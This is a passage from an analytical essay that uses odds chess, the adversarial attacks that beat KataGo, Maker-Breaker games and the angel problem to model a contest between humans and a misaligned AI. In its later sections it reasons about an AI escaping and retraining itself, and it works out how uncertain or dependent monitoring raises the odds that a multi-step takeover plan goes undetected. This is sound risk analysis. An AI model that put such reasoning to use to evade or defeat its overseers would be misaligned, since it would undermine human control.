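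Rescoring the challenge to count draws as human wins would still not solve the problem. Leela repeated moves to draw those games because half a point was a good result from a losing position. If a draw had counted as a loss, Leela would have gained nothing by repeating moves and would have done better to keep setting traps. The human would then have had to force a draw instead of waiting for Leela to offer one. A player who is far ahead can often do this by exchanging pieces, but these games don't show how often that would work against Leela in blitz.

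Armageddon chess games, in which Black needs only a draw, provide direct evidence that people adjust their play to the result they need. *Analysing Armageddon Games*, an article on Lichess, used Norway Chess games from 2021 onwards to measure how much each move raised or lowered the position's "sharpness", or roughly how risky it was for both players. The two sides' play had already diverged after five moves. Black made the position calmer with almost every move, while White took more risks.

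Draw odds also change preparation. In modolief's thread, Kaufman describes a line of the Philidor Defence that he had prepared for Rybka's draw-odds match against Benjamin. Benjamin lost all three games in which Rybka used it. A few months later, Kaufman played the same line against Benjamin in an ordinary tournament, and Benjamin agreed to a quick draw. Kaufman was a far weaker opponent than Rybka, but Benjamin's goal was also different. Kaufman thought that a draw guaranteed Benjamin at least a share of first place.

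The people running a program can also decide to take a draw. In the third game of the July 2008 match, Dzindzichashvili had a winning position but was running short of time, and offered a draw. Rybka's team accepted. Kaufman later let Rybka play both sides from the final position, and White won. Under normal scoring, the draw gave Rybka half a point from a lost position, but under draw odds the team would have had good reason to refuse it and hope that Dzindzichashvili made a mistake under time pressure. The 3–1 result from the recount therefore doesn't show what would have happened under those rules. Kaufman had also set Rybka to value a draw at 0.6 pawns below equality, so that Dzindzichashvili could not easily escape with one after losing most of his initial advantage, and a different setting would have produced different games.

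Rescoring would be more useful if only one side could adapt. If people knew that a draw was enough and Leela played exactly as before, they should expect at least 42% in a repeat of the Jerusalem match, apart from luck, because they could always go on playing as they had. If only Leela adapted, they should expect at most 42%. When both adapt, the result could be higher or lower.

The published scores are compatible with a wide range of answers. If Leela had refused all eight draws in Jerusalem and won those games as often as it won the decisive ones, people would have held out in about 22% of the games instead of 42%. If instead Leela had played as it did, and people could have forced a draw at some point in half of the games they lost, they would have held out in 71%. Nobody knows whether either assumption is close to the truth.

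A real test would need a program prepared for the new rule. One could start by changing the value it assigns to a draw, though Kaufman warns that a small change does too little and a large one weakens its play. Leela's networks learned odds chess under normal scoring, and retraining them to treat a draw as a loss might bring another large gain. The match between Rybka and Benjamin is closer to a direct test than any recount because both sides knew the rule beforehand, but it had no material handicap and used a much weaker program.

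The same difficulty affects estimates of a contest between people and a misaligned AI. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of stalemate, the formula values the easier goal at about 530 Elo, but the 60% would depend on what each side wanted. An AI that needed only to persist could make a stalemate more likely by avoiding risky attacks, while one that needed a complete win would have to take those risks and might be caught. Likewise, people content to hold out might accept a stalemate that people set on shutting the AI down would try to break.

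## Can a weaker player hold out by playing to the other side's weaknesses?

Chess programs look ahead and judge the positions they reach. This works badly when the position hardly changes within the program's search range. If the pawns are locked, one side can be well ahead in material and still have no way through. A program that mostly counts material will score nearly every continuation as winning, so its scores do little to distinguish the one slow plan that might break through. Anti-computer play means aiming for such positions by keeping the pawns locked, avoiding tactics and manoeuvring slowly.

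In chess, a fortress is a position that the stronger side cannot break into. The defender can move a piece back and forth until each player has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the game is then a draw under the fifty-move rule. Benjamin played similarly to draw with Rybka in 139 moves.

Grandmaster Andrew Tang, a specialist in very fast chess, used fortresses against an early version of Leela. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes eight games in which each side had one minute. Tang won none but drew three, all with fortresses and the fifty-move rule, and the longest took 170 moves. Over the whole 44-game match he won once and drew six times, so he avoided defeat in 16% of the games and won 2%. He won because Leela gave away its queen after searching for less than a tenth of a second, not because of a blocked position.

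### Milov against Rybka

In September 2008 Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world, played eight slow games against the chess engine Rybka at three different handicaps (Kaufman, 2008, *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*).

| Milov's advantage | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pieces only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rybka lacks the pawn in front of its king's bishop | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rybka lacks a rook, Milov a knight | 1 | 3 | 0 |

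Milov won the match 4.5–3.5. Only one player had beaten Rybka in a match before, and that player started a knight ahead. Milov lost just one of the eight games but won only two, so the match is much better evidence that he could hold out than that he could win. By the formula used for the Jerusalem match, needing only a draw would have been worth about 530 Elo to him, although eight games at mixed handicaps are too few for that number to mean much.

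According to Kaufman, Milov avoided complicated tactics as much as he could. In one of his wins, the position became closed early. Milov prepared an attack on the side where he had an extra pawn, while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late to counterattack.

When Rybka was behind in material, it often tried to block the position itself to improve its chances of a draw. This is a sensible way to hold out unless the opponent understands blocked positions better, as Milov, the human player, still did in 2008. Kaufman wanted to correct the habit before Rybka played more handicap matches, and thought that a higher contempt setting might have prevented some of the blocking moves.

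### Programs that block positions on purpose

Kaufman already considered Rybka 3 much better at blocked positions than earlier versions. By 2026, a handicapped program could use such positions against people. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that in the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela often played for a closed position in which its opponent could not see how to win without giving back material.

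The chess engine Leela plays differently depending on which pieces it has. It is more likely to take risks to win when it starts without its two knights but still has its queen. People have more chances to make mistakes in a messy position, and in a closed one they have no obvious way to use their extra pieces.

This suggests that people can no longer expect to outplay the best programs just by locking the pawns. The evidence is indirect, though, because a program can be very good at setting problems for people in closed positions and still fail to recognise some fortresses.

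### Protecting a lead in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The handicap games described here also gave White an extra half point, which ruled out draws. Unlike in chess, a player who starts with an advantage only has to keep some of it to win, so handicap Go is a better model of holding out than odds chess.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, played three games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, with a two-stone handicap. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviews in *go lives*, estimates that handicap is worth about 18 points.

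Shin lost the first game. KataGo played a strange third move, and Shin responded too defensively, then overcorrected by starting a fight in the centre. For the second game he chose a long, memorised opening sequence that fills a large part of one corner. He wanted to leave KataGo less open board on which to catch up, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

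If the handicap was worth about 18 points, KataGo gained roughly 14 points on Shin in the second game and 7 in the third. It outplayed him in both games but lost, because he only had to stay ahead.

The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Morse also believes the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap play. FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who get a minute per move.

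### Training a program to beat KataGo

titotal guessed that the most likely way to beat a full-strength Stockfish would be to stumble on a bug. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, went looking for one in KataGo by training a second program to do nothing except beat it.

The attacking program started with random play and learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats, rather than by playing itself as Go programs normally do. To specialize it further, the researchers trained it only on its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo, and had it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. An untrained program would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo, so they first matched it against an early version of KataGo. Once the attacker was winning often enough, they switched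 to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker.

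The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

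Even so, the attacker was bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It also won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had not trained against. Elo ratings cannot describe this, because under Elo, a player who beats the champion should also beat the people the champion beats.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional with that head start would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

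This complicates titotal's conclusion that a large enough lead in resources can make up for any lead in intelligence. With nine extra stones, KataGo had more resources and, by any ordinary measure, more skill, and still lost. A lead in resources protects a side only if that side has no weakness like this one. Neither human defenders nor an AI planning to resist them can be sure they have no such weakness.

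### Attempts to train the weakness away

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that searched 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

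Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network can.

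The next table shows how newly trained attackers did against a defending program that searched far more than it needed to for superhuman play, or for top human play in the last row. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, the third from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
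|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Training on rings, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows show that every defended program remained beatable, but they don't rank the defences fairly, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the 17.5% comes from only 40 games. The successful attacks in the table all used some form of the ring, with differences that people would find minor. Another attacker found a new trick against the December 2023 version. It got KataGo to give up two stones where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more.

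The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Protecting a program against any one attack also took little computing power, as long as the attacker didn't adapt. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think a program trained on enough different attacks might eventually become secure.

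*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent design that alternates layers that process small areas of the board with transformer layers that process the whole board. In tests based on 24 games from the original research, this design cut the first ring attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, that attacker had never trained against the new network, and earlier defences that also did well against old attackers then lost to retrained ones.

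A chess fortress stops the opponent from making progress but creates no chance to win, so it is useful to a side that only has to hold out. By contrast, the ring trick used against KataGo turns an apparently hopeless position into a win, often within a few moves. A similar trick in a contest with an AI could give either side a complete victory, even if that side had been losing.

### How much practice an exploit needs

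Finding the ring trick took the attacker the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of training on one powerful graphics processor, always against a KataGo that stayed the same between upgrades. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since it became public in 2019 had exploited the weakness.

Using the trick took much less than finding it. Pelrine learned it from game records, and other people later used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop a method on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. Shin's preparation also relied on access to his opponent, KataGo, which had supplied the answers he memorised for his opening. For a rematch in which his only advantage would be the White pieces, Milov likewise asked for a copy of his opponent, Rybka, along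 with comparable hardware and enough prize money to justify about a month of preparation. Kaufman doubted that any human could score more than about 30% on those terms.

A contest with few rehearsals thus favours the side that can practise on a copy of the other. At first this should be the humans, since an AI's developers can freeze a copy and attack it thousands of times before release. An AI has no copy of humanity, though it could practise on models of people, as Leela did with Maia. But a model of how individuals choose chess moves is very different from a model of how governments would respond to an emergency.

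The developers' advantage lasts only while their copy still resembles the AI they are facing. A modest change to KataGo's training made the original attacker useless, and making it effective again took about another 1,150 processor-days of practice against the changed versions. An AI that had escaped and retrained itself might no longer have the weaknesses its developers had found, and they might not have a copy of the new version to practise on. They would then have to rely on methods that need less knowledge of the opponent, such as avoiding complications and giving it less room to act. In the games against Milov and Shin, such methods worked best for a player who already had an advantage to protect.

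## Can a change of goal alone reverse who wins?

Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, so any figure for how much an easier goal helps a player is an estimate, and it changes as players adapt to the goal. For some simpler games, mathematicians have proved who wins with perfect play. In a few of these, changing what a player needs to win changes the winner, even with the same board and moves.

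Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check by hand. Number the squares like this:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the first player to get three in a row wins, and two good players always draw. *Positional Games* (Krivelevich, 2014) surveys related games between two players called Maker and Breaker. In the tic-tac-toe version, Maker needs three in a row, while Breaker only needs to prevent it, and Breaker's own rows don't count. Draws are impossible, so one of the two can always force a win.

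If Maker moves first, Maker wins by taking the centre. Breaker can reply in a corner or on an edge, and all corners are equivalent, as are all edges:

- **Corner.** Breaker takes 1. Maker takes 3, which threatens 3-5-7, so Breaker has to take 7. Maker then takes 6, threatening both 3-6-9 and 4-5-6, and Breaker can block only one of them.
- **Edge.** Breaker takes 2. Maker takes 1, which threatens 1-5-9, so Breaker has to take 9. Maker then takes 4, threatening both 1-4-7 and 4-5-6.

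Taking the centre does not save Breaker either. In an example from Koepke (2025), *Solving Maker-Breaker Games on 5-uniform hypergraphs is PSPACE-complete*, Maker opens with square 1, Breaker takes the centre (square 5) and Maker takes square 9. Maker can now make a double threat by taking either 3 or 7, and Breaker cannot block both squares.

Maker's winning sequence against a corner reply would fail in the ordinary game. A second player holding 1 and 7 would threaten to complete 1-4-7, so the first player would have to take 4 instead of 6. Maker can ignore that threat because Breaker gains nothing by completing a row.

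Breaker's position is therefore worse than having draw odds. With draw odds, the second player would win at tic-tac-toe, since that player can always draw. Breaker also needs only to avoid defeat, but cannot force the opponent to stop and defend. By the same reasoning, people who could only block an AI's attempts would be weaker than people who could also threaten to shut it down, even if they only wanted to hold out.

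Breaker can always win by moving first. Breaker takes the centre, which blocks all four lines through it, and divides the other squares into pairs of one corner and one edge: 1 and 2, 3 and 6, 9 and 8, 7 and 4. Whenever Maker takes one square of a pair, Breaker takes the other. Each of the four remaining lines contains a complete pair, so Maker can never finish one. Breaker doesn't need to look ahead to follow this "pairing strategy".

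| Rules | Who moves first | Winner with best play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | First player | Nobody |
| Ordinary, with draw odds for the second player | First player | Second player |
| Maker-Breaker | Maker | Maker |
| Maker-Breaker | Breaker | Breaker |

Switching from draw odds to Maker-Breaker rules turns a second-player win into a first-player win, while the board, the moves and the order of play stay the same.

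Changing a player's goal doesn't always change who wins. In Hex, two players claim hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides of the board. Krivelevich explains that a player succeeds exactly when they stop the opponent from succeeding. Asking one player only to block would therefore change nothing, because Hex has no draws that could count as wins for the blocker.

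### A danger score for Breaker

Checking every line of play soon becomes impossible on larger boards. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and John Selfridge found a test that avoids this. Suppose a game has several winning lines, and that line A contains |A| squares. Breaker can force a win, even when Maker moves first, if

Σ 2^(−|A|) < 1/2,

where the sum covers every winning line. The proof gives Breaker a method for winning:

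1. Give each line a danger score of 1/2 to the power of the number of squares Maker still needs. A line that needs three squares scores 1/8, one that needs a single square scores 1/2, and a complete line scores 1. Once Breaker has a square in a line, it scores 0. As long as the total stays below 1, Maker has not completed a line.
2. On each turn, Breaker takes the square whose lines have the highest combined score. Those lines drop to 0.
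3. Maker's next move doubles the score of every open line through the square Maker takes. This adds no more than Breaker has just removed, because Breaker chose the most dangerous square available.
4. The total therefore never grows over a full round. Maker's opening move comes before Breaker can respond, and it can at most double the total, so a starting total below 1/2 is low enough.

In five in a row on a five-by-five board, the 12 lines score 1/32 each, for a total of 3/8, so Breaker wins. In tic-tac-toe on the usual three-by-three board, the eight lines score 1/8 each, for a total of 1, so the test doesn't guarantee that Breaker wins, and Maker does win when moving first. If Breaker moves first and takes the centre, the total falls to 1/2. Maker's best reply, a corner, raises it only to 3/4, and Breaker can keep it below 1 from then on.

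The limit of 1/2 cannot be raised. Krivelevich describes a type of game whose total is exactly 1/2 and which Maker wins. In a small version with five squares, Maker needs square A, one of the two squares B1 and B2, and one of the two squares C1 and C2. That makes four lines of three squares and a total of 1/2. Maker wins by taking A first and then, whenever Breaker takes one square of a pair, taking the other. If one of the four lines no longer counts as a win, the total drops to 3/8 and Breaker wins.

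When every line has k squares, Breaker wins whenever there are fewer than 2^(k−1) lines. Breaker is therefore sure to win against up to 511 ten-square lines, or 524,287 twenty-square lines. If each line stands for a plan and each square for a step, every extra step doubles the number of plans that Breaker can certainly stop. This result quantifies the trade-off between an AI that needs many steps to succeed and people who have to stop every plan. However, it relies on assumptions that favor Breaker, who can see every plan and permanently block any step in a single move.

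Under those assumptions, Maker's intelligence makes no difference when the starting total is below 1/2, because no opponent can then beat a Breaker who adds up the scores and takes the highest. titotal's conclusion that resources can outweigh intelligence is a theorem here, with a formula for how large the lead in resources has to be.

Both players can also aim for Breaker's goal. On the five-by-five board, each could follow Breaker's method and would end up with at least one square in every line. This is like a stalemate in which the AI persists and people hold out.

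### How many moves a goal is worth

Some goals are so easy for Maker that Breaker needs several moves per turn to have a chance. Mathematicians call games with these extra moves "biased". *Sharp thresholds for half-random games I* (2015) describes extra moves as a standard way to measure how robust a winning strategy is. Extra minutes similarly measure the value of draw odds in chess.

The best-understood example is the connectivity game. It starts with n points and a possible link between every two of them, which mathematicians call a complete graph. Maker claims one link per turn and wins by connecting all the points into a single network. Breaker claims b links per turn and wins by leaving at least one point cut off from the others. For large n, the winner changes at about

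b = n / ln n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Maker wins below this threshold and Breaker wins above it.

For 1,000 points, the formula gives 1,000 / 6.91, or about 145, so Breaker needs roughly 145 moves for each of Maker's to make the two goals equally hard. At that rate, Maker ends up with about 3,400 of the 499,500 links, while a network needs only 999. The formula becomes exact only as n grows without limit, so the true threshold for 1,000 points may differ somewhat.

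The logarithm comes from Breaker's strategy, which is to take every link to one point. Breaker first collects a group of points that Maker has not touched, then spreads new links evenly across them. Maker can rescue only one point per turn, and Breaker gives up on that one. When k points remain, each gets b/k new links per turn, so the last point gets about b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) links in total, or roughly b ln n. Breaker needs nearly n links there, so b must be about n / ln n.

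Václav Chvátal and Paul Erdős proved in the 1970s that the threshold lay between about a quarter of this value and the full value, according to *Doubly biased Maker-Breaker Connectivity game* (2011). *Asymptotic random graph intuition for the biased connectivity game* (Gebauer and Szabó, 2009) closed the gap by showing that Maker can win almost up to the full value.

Erdős had guessed the answer by imagining that both players chose their links at random, which gives about the same threshold as two perfect players. So in this game, making both sides equally better does not change who wins, and only the number of moves matters. The result does not cover cases where one side is much better than the other.

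Changing Maker's goal can reverse who wins, even if the handicap stays the same. Suppose the two players claim links between 1,000 points, with Maker claiming one per turn and Breaker claiming 80. Maker wins if the goal is to connect all the points, but Breaker wins if the goal is to form a triangle, meaning three points all linked to each other. The triangle is easier to prevent even though it needs only 3 links, while connecting all the points needs at least 999.

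Breaker can prevent a triangle by answering each of Maker's links with 40 links at each end, starting with any that would complete a triangle. Each point has only 999 possible links, so Maker can get at most about 25 at any one point. A new link therefore never creates more threats at either end than Breaker's 40 links can block. The best bounds in *Structure-biased Maker-Breaker Games* (2025) suggest that around 45 to 52 links per turn would be enough for Breaker.

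To connect the points, Maker needs at least one link between every possible group of points and the rest. Maker must therefore block Breaker from owning all the links around any group. Krivelevich gives a version of the danger score for biased games, and with the roles swapped the total is about 0.19, below 1/2. The same task can thus be seen as building one thing or preventing many others, so calling one side the attacker does not settle which side has the harder job. Maker's network was hard to stop despite its size because so many different links would do.

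### The angel problem

Maker-Breaker games on a finite board eventually end, but the mathematician John Conway popularised a game that one side can win only by lasting forever. That game is a closer match for an AI whose only goal is to persist.

An angel stands on an infinite chessboard. On each turn, a devil removes one square from anywhere on the board, and the angel then jumps to a remaining square. An angel of power p can jump to any square a chess king could reach in p moves, and can fly over missing squares. The devil wins if the angel ever has nowhere to land, and otherwise the angel wins.

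*The Angel Problem* (Conway, 1996) reports Elwyn Berlekamp's result that an angel of power 1 loses on any board of at least 32 by 33 squares. At the time, nobody could prove that any angel could escape, even one of power 1,000. Conway offered $100 for a proof that a strong enough angel could win and $1,000 for a proof that the devil could trap an angel of any power.

The problem is hard partly because the devil cannot make a lasting mistake. A missing square can only hinder the angel, so even a foolish move leaves the devil better off than at the start. Most people suggested giving the angel a formula for judging the danger from missing squares, similar to Breaker's danger score. Conway found that such formulas usually fail. If the formula gives the most weight to nearby gaps, the devil can build an enormous horseshoe-shaped trap far to the north, then drive the angel into it by repeatedly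 removing the square just south of the angel.

Conway and Andreas Blass proved that the devil can also catch any angel that has to move further north on every turn, whatever its power. The devil chooses a distant row and starts removing widely spaced squares along the part the angel could reach. As the angel approaches, it can reach less of the row, so the devil concentrates on a narrower stretch until no squares are left there. The devil repeats this on the rows below to make the barrier too thick to fly over. The devil would still win if the angel could retreat by up to a million squares.

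Several mathematicians found independent proofs in 2006 and 2007 that the angel can escape. Máthé's *The Angel of power 2 wins* (2007) and Kloster's *A Solution to the Angel Problem* both showed that power 2 is enough. An angel of power 2 can therefore survive forever if it only has to keep moving, even though an angel of power 1,000 loses if it has to keep gaining ground.

Máthé's proof replaces the devil with a "nice devil", who never removes a square that the angel has visited or could have visited on an earlier turn. Máthé shows that if an ordinary devil can trap the angel, a nice devil can confine it to a limited area. Máthé therefore only needs to find a way for the angel to leave every limited area against the nice devil.

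The angel does this by treating missing squares as walls. It imagines that everything to its west is already missing and runs along the edge of that wall, keeping it on its left. With power 2, it passes at least two sides of wall squares per turn. A single square has four sides, but n connected squares have at most 2n + 2 exposed sides, or about two per square in a long wall. The devil adds one square per turn, so the wall cannot grow faster than the angel runs, and the devil can never close it around the angel.

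Kloster's more direct rule has the angel head north, but go around missing squares if the extra distance is at most twice the number of missing squares it avoids.

Speed 2 is also the exact threshold for a piece that walks instead of flying. Máthé explains that the devil can catch it at any lower speed, including fractional speeds, but that it escapes at speed 2 or above. A small increase in speed can therefore change who wins, but only if it crosses that threshold.

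The angel wins even though it has to avoid every trap and the devil needs only one to work, so a side that must succeed every time is not bound to lose. But surviving gives the angel little control. Kloster shows that the devil can force it to travel any distance in any direction, or around a spiral of walls. People who could not remove an AI might still be able to keep it busy avoiding removal, which would matter a great deal if the AI wanted anything besides survival.

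### Rules, information and mistakes

All these results depend on fixed rules. Babic (2026) reports in *The angel problem on triangular and hexagonal boards* that even an angel of power 1 escapes on a board made of triangles, so changing the shape of the cells is enough to change who wins. The rules also guarantee that a blocked square stays blocked and that no new winning lines appear. An AI, however, might regain access to a machine that people had taken from it, or invent a plan that nobody had considered. Such a plan would be like an additional winning line in a Maker-Breaker game, which can only help Maker.

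Both players also normally see every move, and the thresholds can fall sharply when one player can't. In *Maker playing against an invisible Breaker*, Clemens, Hamann and colleagues (2025) studied a connectivity game in which Maker discovers that Breaker owns a link only by trying to claim it, which wastes the move. On a large board, Maker is almost certain to win only if Breaker has no more than two moves for each of Maker's. When Maker can see Breaker's moves, that limit is about 145 on a board of 1,000 points. If the invisible Breaker has four moves for each of Maker's, it can keep Maker's chance of winning to at most 1/2, and with six, to at most 1/6.

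Late information does less harm than missing information, at least on an infinite board. In *Sneaky Angel and Devil Game*, Bernstein, Crone and colleagues (2021) proved that the devil can still trap an angel of power 1 if the devil learns of each of the angel's moves a fixed number of turns late. This holds however long the delay is, because the devil has room to build larger walls further away. Searching for an opponent who stays hidden is a different and harder problem.

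The assumption of flawless play is the furthest from reality. Krivelevich assumes that both players have unlimited computing power, so the winner is settled before the first move. Working out who wins can be extremely hard. Galliot (2025), in *4-uniform Maker-Breaker and Maker-Maker games are PSPACE-complete*, proved that the problem is this hard even when every winning line has just four squares. Nobody knows a method that stays fast as such boards grow, and most experts think none exists. A fast method exists for lines of at most three squares. The first player can force a win at tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four-by-four cube, but one of the people who solved the game estimated that the full strategy would be as thick as a phone book.

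A player who has a winning strategy in theory but cannot find it can still lose to a cleverer opponent. Odds chess measures how often that happens between particular players, but these theorems do not account for it. The theorems are most useful when the winning method is simple enough to follow without mistakes, as with Breaker's pairs and danger scores. Human defenders would benefit most from a goal they could reach by following such a rule, because a more intelligent opponent would then have no errors to exploit.

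## Is a side that must succeed every time bound to lose?

The angel of power 2 avoids every trap because it never makes a mistake, but human defenders will make mistakes, so their chance of losing depends on how the risk of a fatal one adds up over time. A common argument is that any risk, however small, leads to disaster if people keep taking it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker made this argument about security systems, and *Designing for perpetual control* applies it to an AI that keeps changing itself as it learns. If only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe, the AI should eventually make an unsafe one. The essay quotes a 2024 remark by Yampolskiy that computer scientists are promising a "perpetual safety device", which would guarantee that each new version is as safe as the last.

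People have long made the same argument about nuclear weapons. C. P. Snow, a British novelist and scientist, claimed in 1960 that a nuclear war was mathematically certain to break out in the next ten years, according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). In *Nuclear War*, the cryptographer Hellman compares relying on nuclear deterrence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with one bullet in a 600-chambered revolver has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but will die eventually. Hellman counts every small war, false alarm and stray missile as another pull of the trigger.

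### When small risks add up to certain defeat

Call the hazard in the first round h₁, in the second h₂, and so on. The probability of lasting n rounds is the product

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

If a side has a 1% chance of failing in each round, its chance of lasting 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or 37%. Its chance of lasting 500 rounds is below 1%, and the figure approaches zero as the rounds continue. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each round, the chance of survival stays near 98% however long the contest lasts.

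A side that must succeed every time has some chance of lasting forever exactly when its hazards have a finite sum, provided that no single round means certain defeat. The chance of ever being defeated is at most that sum, so hazards of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on give at most a 2% chance of defeat. The chance of surviving a round with hazard h is 1 − h, which is at most e^(−h). The chance of surviving every round is therefore at most e to the power of minus the sum, which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit.

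| Hazard | Sum of all hazards | Survival after 100 rounds | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every round | Unlimited | 37% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the round | Unlimited | 95% | 0% |
| 1%, then 80% of the previous round's | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 1%, then half of the previous round's | 2% | 98% | 98% |

The third row comes from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. The Strategist quotes his calculation that if the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by 20% each year, the total probability for all time is 5%. The article also reports an argument for abolishing nuclear weapons, that even halving the risk each year would never bring it to zero. That is true, but people can have an excellent chance of surviving without the risk reaching zero.

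In the second row, the hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that defeat is eventually certain. However, the chance of survival would take around 10^30 rounds to drop to one half, which at one round a year is far longer than the age of the universe. A side can therefore be "bound to lose" without it mattering in practice, while a constant 1% hazard that lasts only 20 rounds gives an 18% chance of defeat.

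The constant-hazard argument also appears in forecasts about AI systems that build their own successors. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI could do this without human involvement by the end of 2028. He calculates that an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate would fall to roughly 95% accuracy after 50 generations and around 60% after 500, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

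These figures assume that the method is equally accurate every time and that nobody repairs earlier errors. If the error rate started at 0.1% and each generation helped to halve it for the next, the total chance of failure would never exceed 0.2%. If the error rate doubled each time, perhaps because newer systems were harder to check, the method would have only a 28% chance of working through ten generations. The argument from compounding errors depends almost entirely on whether the error rate rises or falls, which can't be determined from this calculation.

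The Strategist objects that human decisions, unlike coin flips, are not independent. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Multiplying the chances of surviving each round still gives the right answer, as long as each round's hazard is estimated given everything that happened in earlier rounds. But a 1% risk this year does not imply a 1% risk every year.

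### The attacker's own run of successes

Hellman begins with a gambling system that is certain to work only with unlimited money. A gambler bets a dollar on a coin toss and doubles the bet after every loss, so the first win recovers all the losses and leaves the gambler a dollar ahead. But a gambler who starts with $1,023 loses all of it after ten straight losses, which happens about once in a thousand tries. An attacker who needs to be lucky only once likewise needs to be able to survive all the failures that come first.

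A single attempt may also depend on a long run of successes. Suppose an AI's plan has ten steps, and each carries a 10% chance that people discover the plan and stop it. The plan succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. In general, if the chance of discovery is d₁ at the first step, d₂ at the second, and so on up to step m, the plan succeeds with probability

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₘ).

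The survival formula also applies here, with steps in place of rounds. If each step carried a 10% risk of discovery, a twenty-step plan would succeed only 12% of the time. To have an even chance with ten steps, the AI would have to keep the risk at each below 6.7%. But if it could survive discovery and start again, five independent attempts at the ten-step plan, with a 10% risk at each step, would give it an 88% chance of at least one success.

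The 35% also assumes that the risk at each step is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the AI doesn't know how good the monitoring is. There is a 50% chance that the monitors can't recognise what it is doing, and a 50% chance that they catch 20% of steps. The average risk per step is still 10%, but the plan now succeeds 55% of the time, because in half of all cases the monitors can't catch the AI. If getting through the first step guarantees getting through the rest, the plan succeeds 90% of the time.

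Dependence between steps can also hurt the AI. Early signs of trouble might make people look harder, which would make later steps riskier for the AI. In the most extreme case, exactly one of the ten steps will expose the plan, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each step still carries a 10% risk, but the plan always fails. Ten steps with a 10% risk each can therefore give any chance of success from zero to 90%.

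Multiplying the probabilities of Vermeer's four requirements for human extinction could understate the risk. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the AI would meet all four only 6% of the time. But an AI clever enough to gain control of missile launchers undetected would probably also be good at deceiving people, so the true figure could be much closer to 50%.

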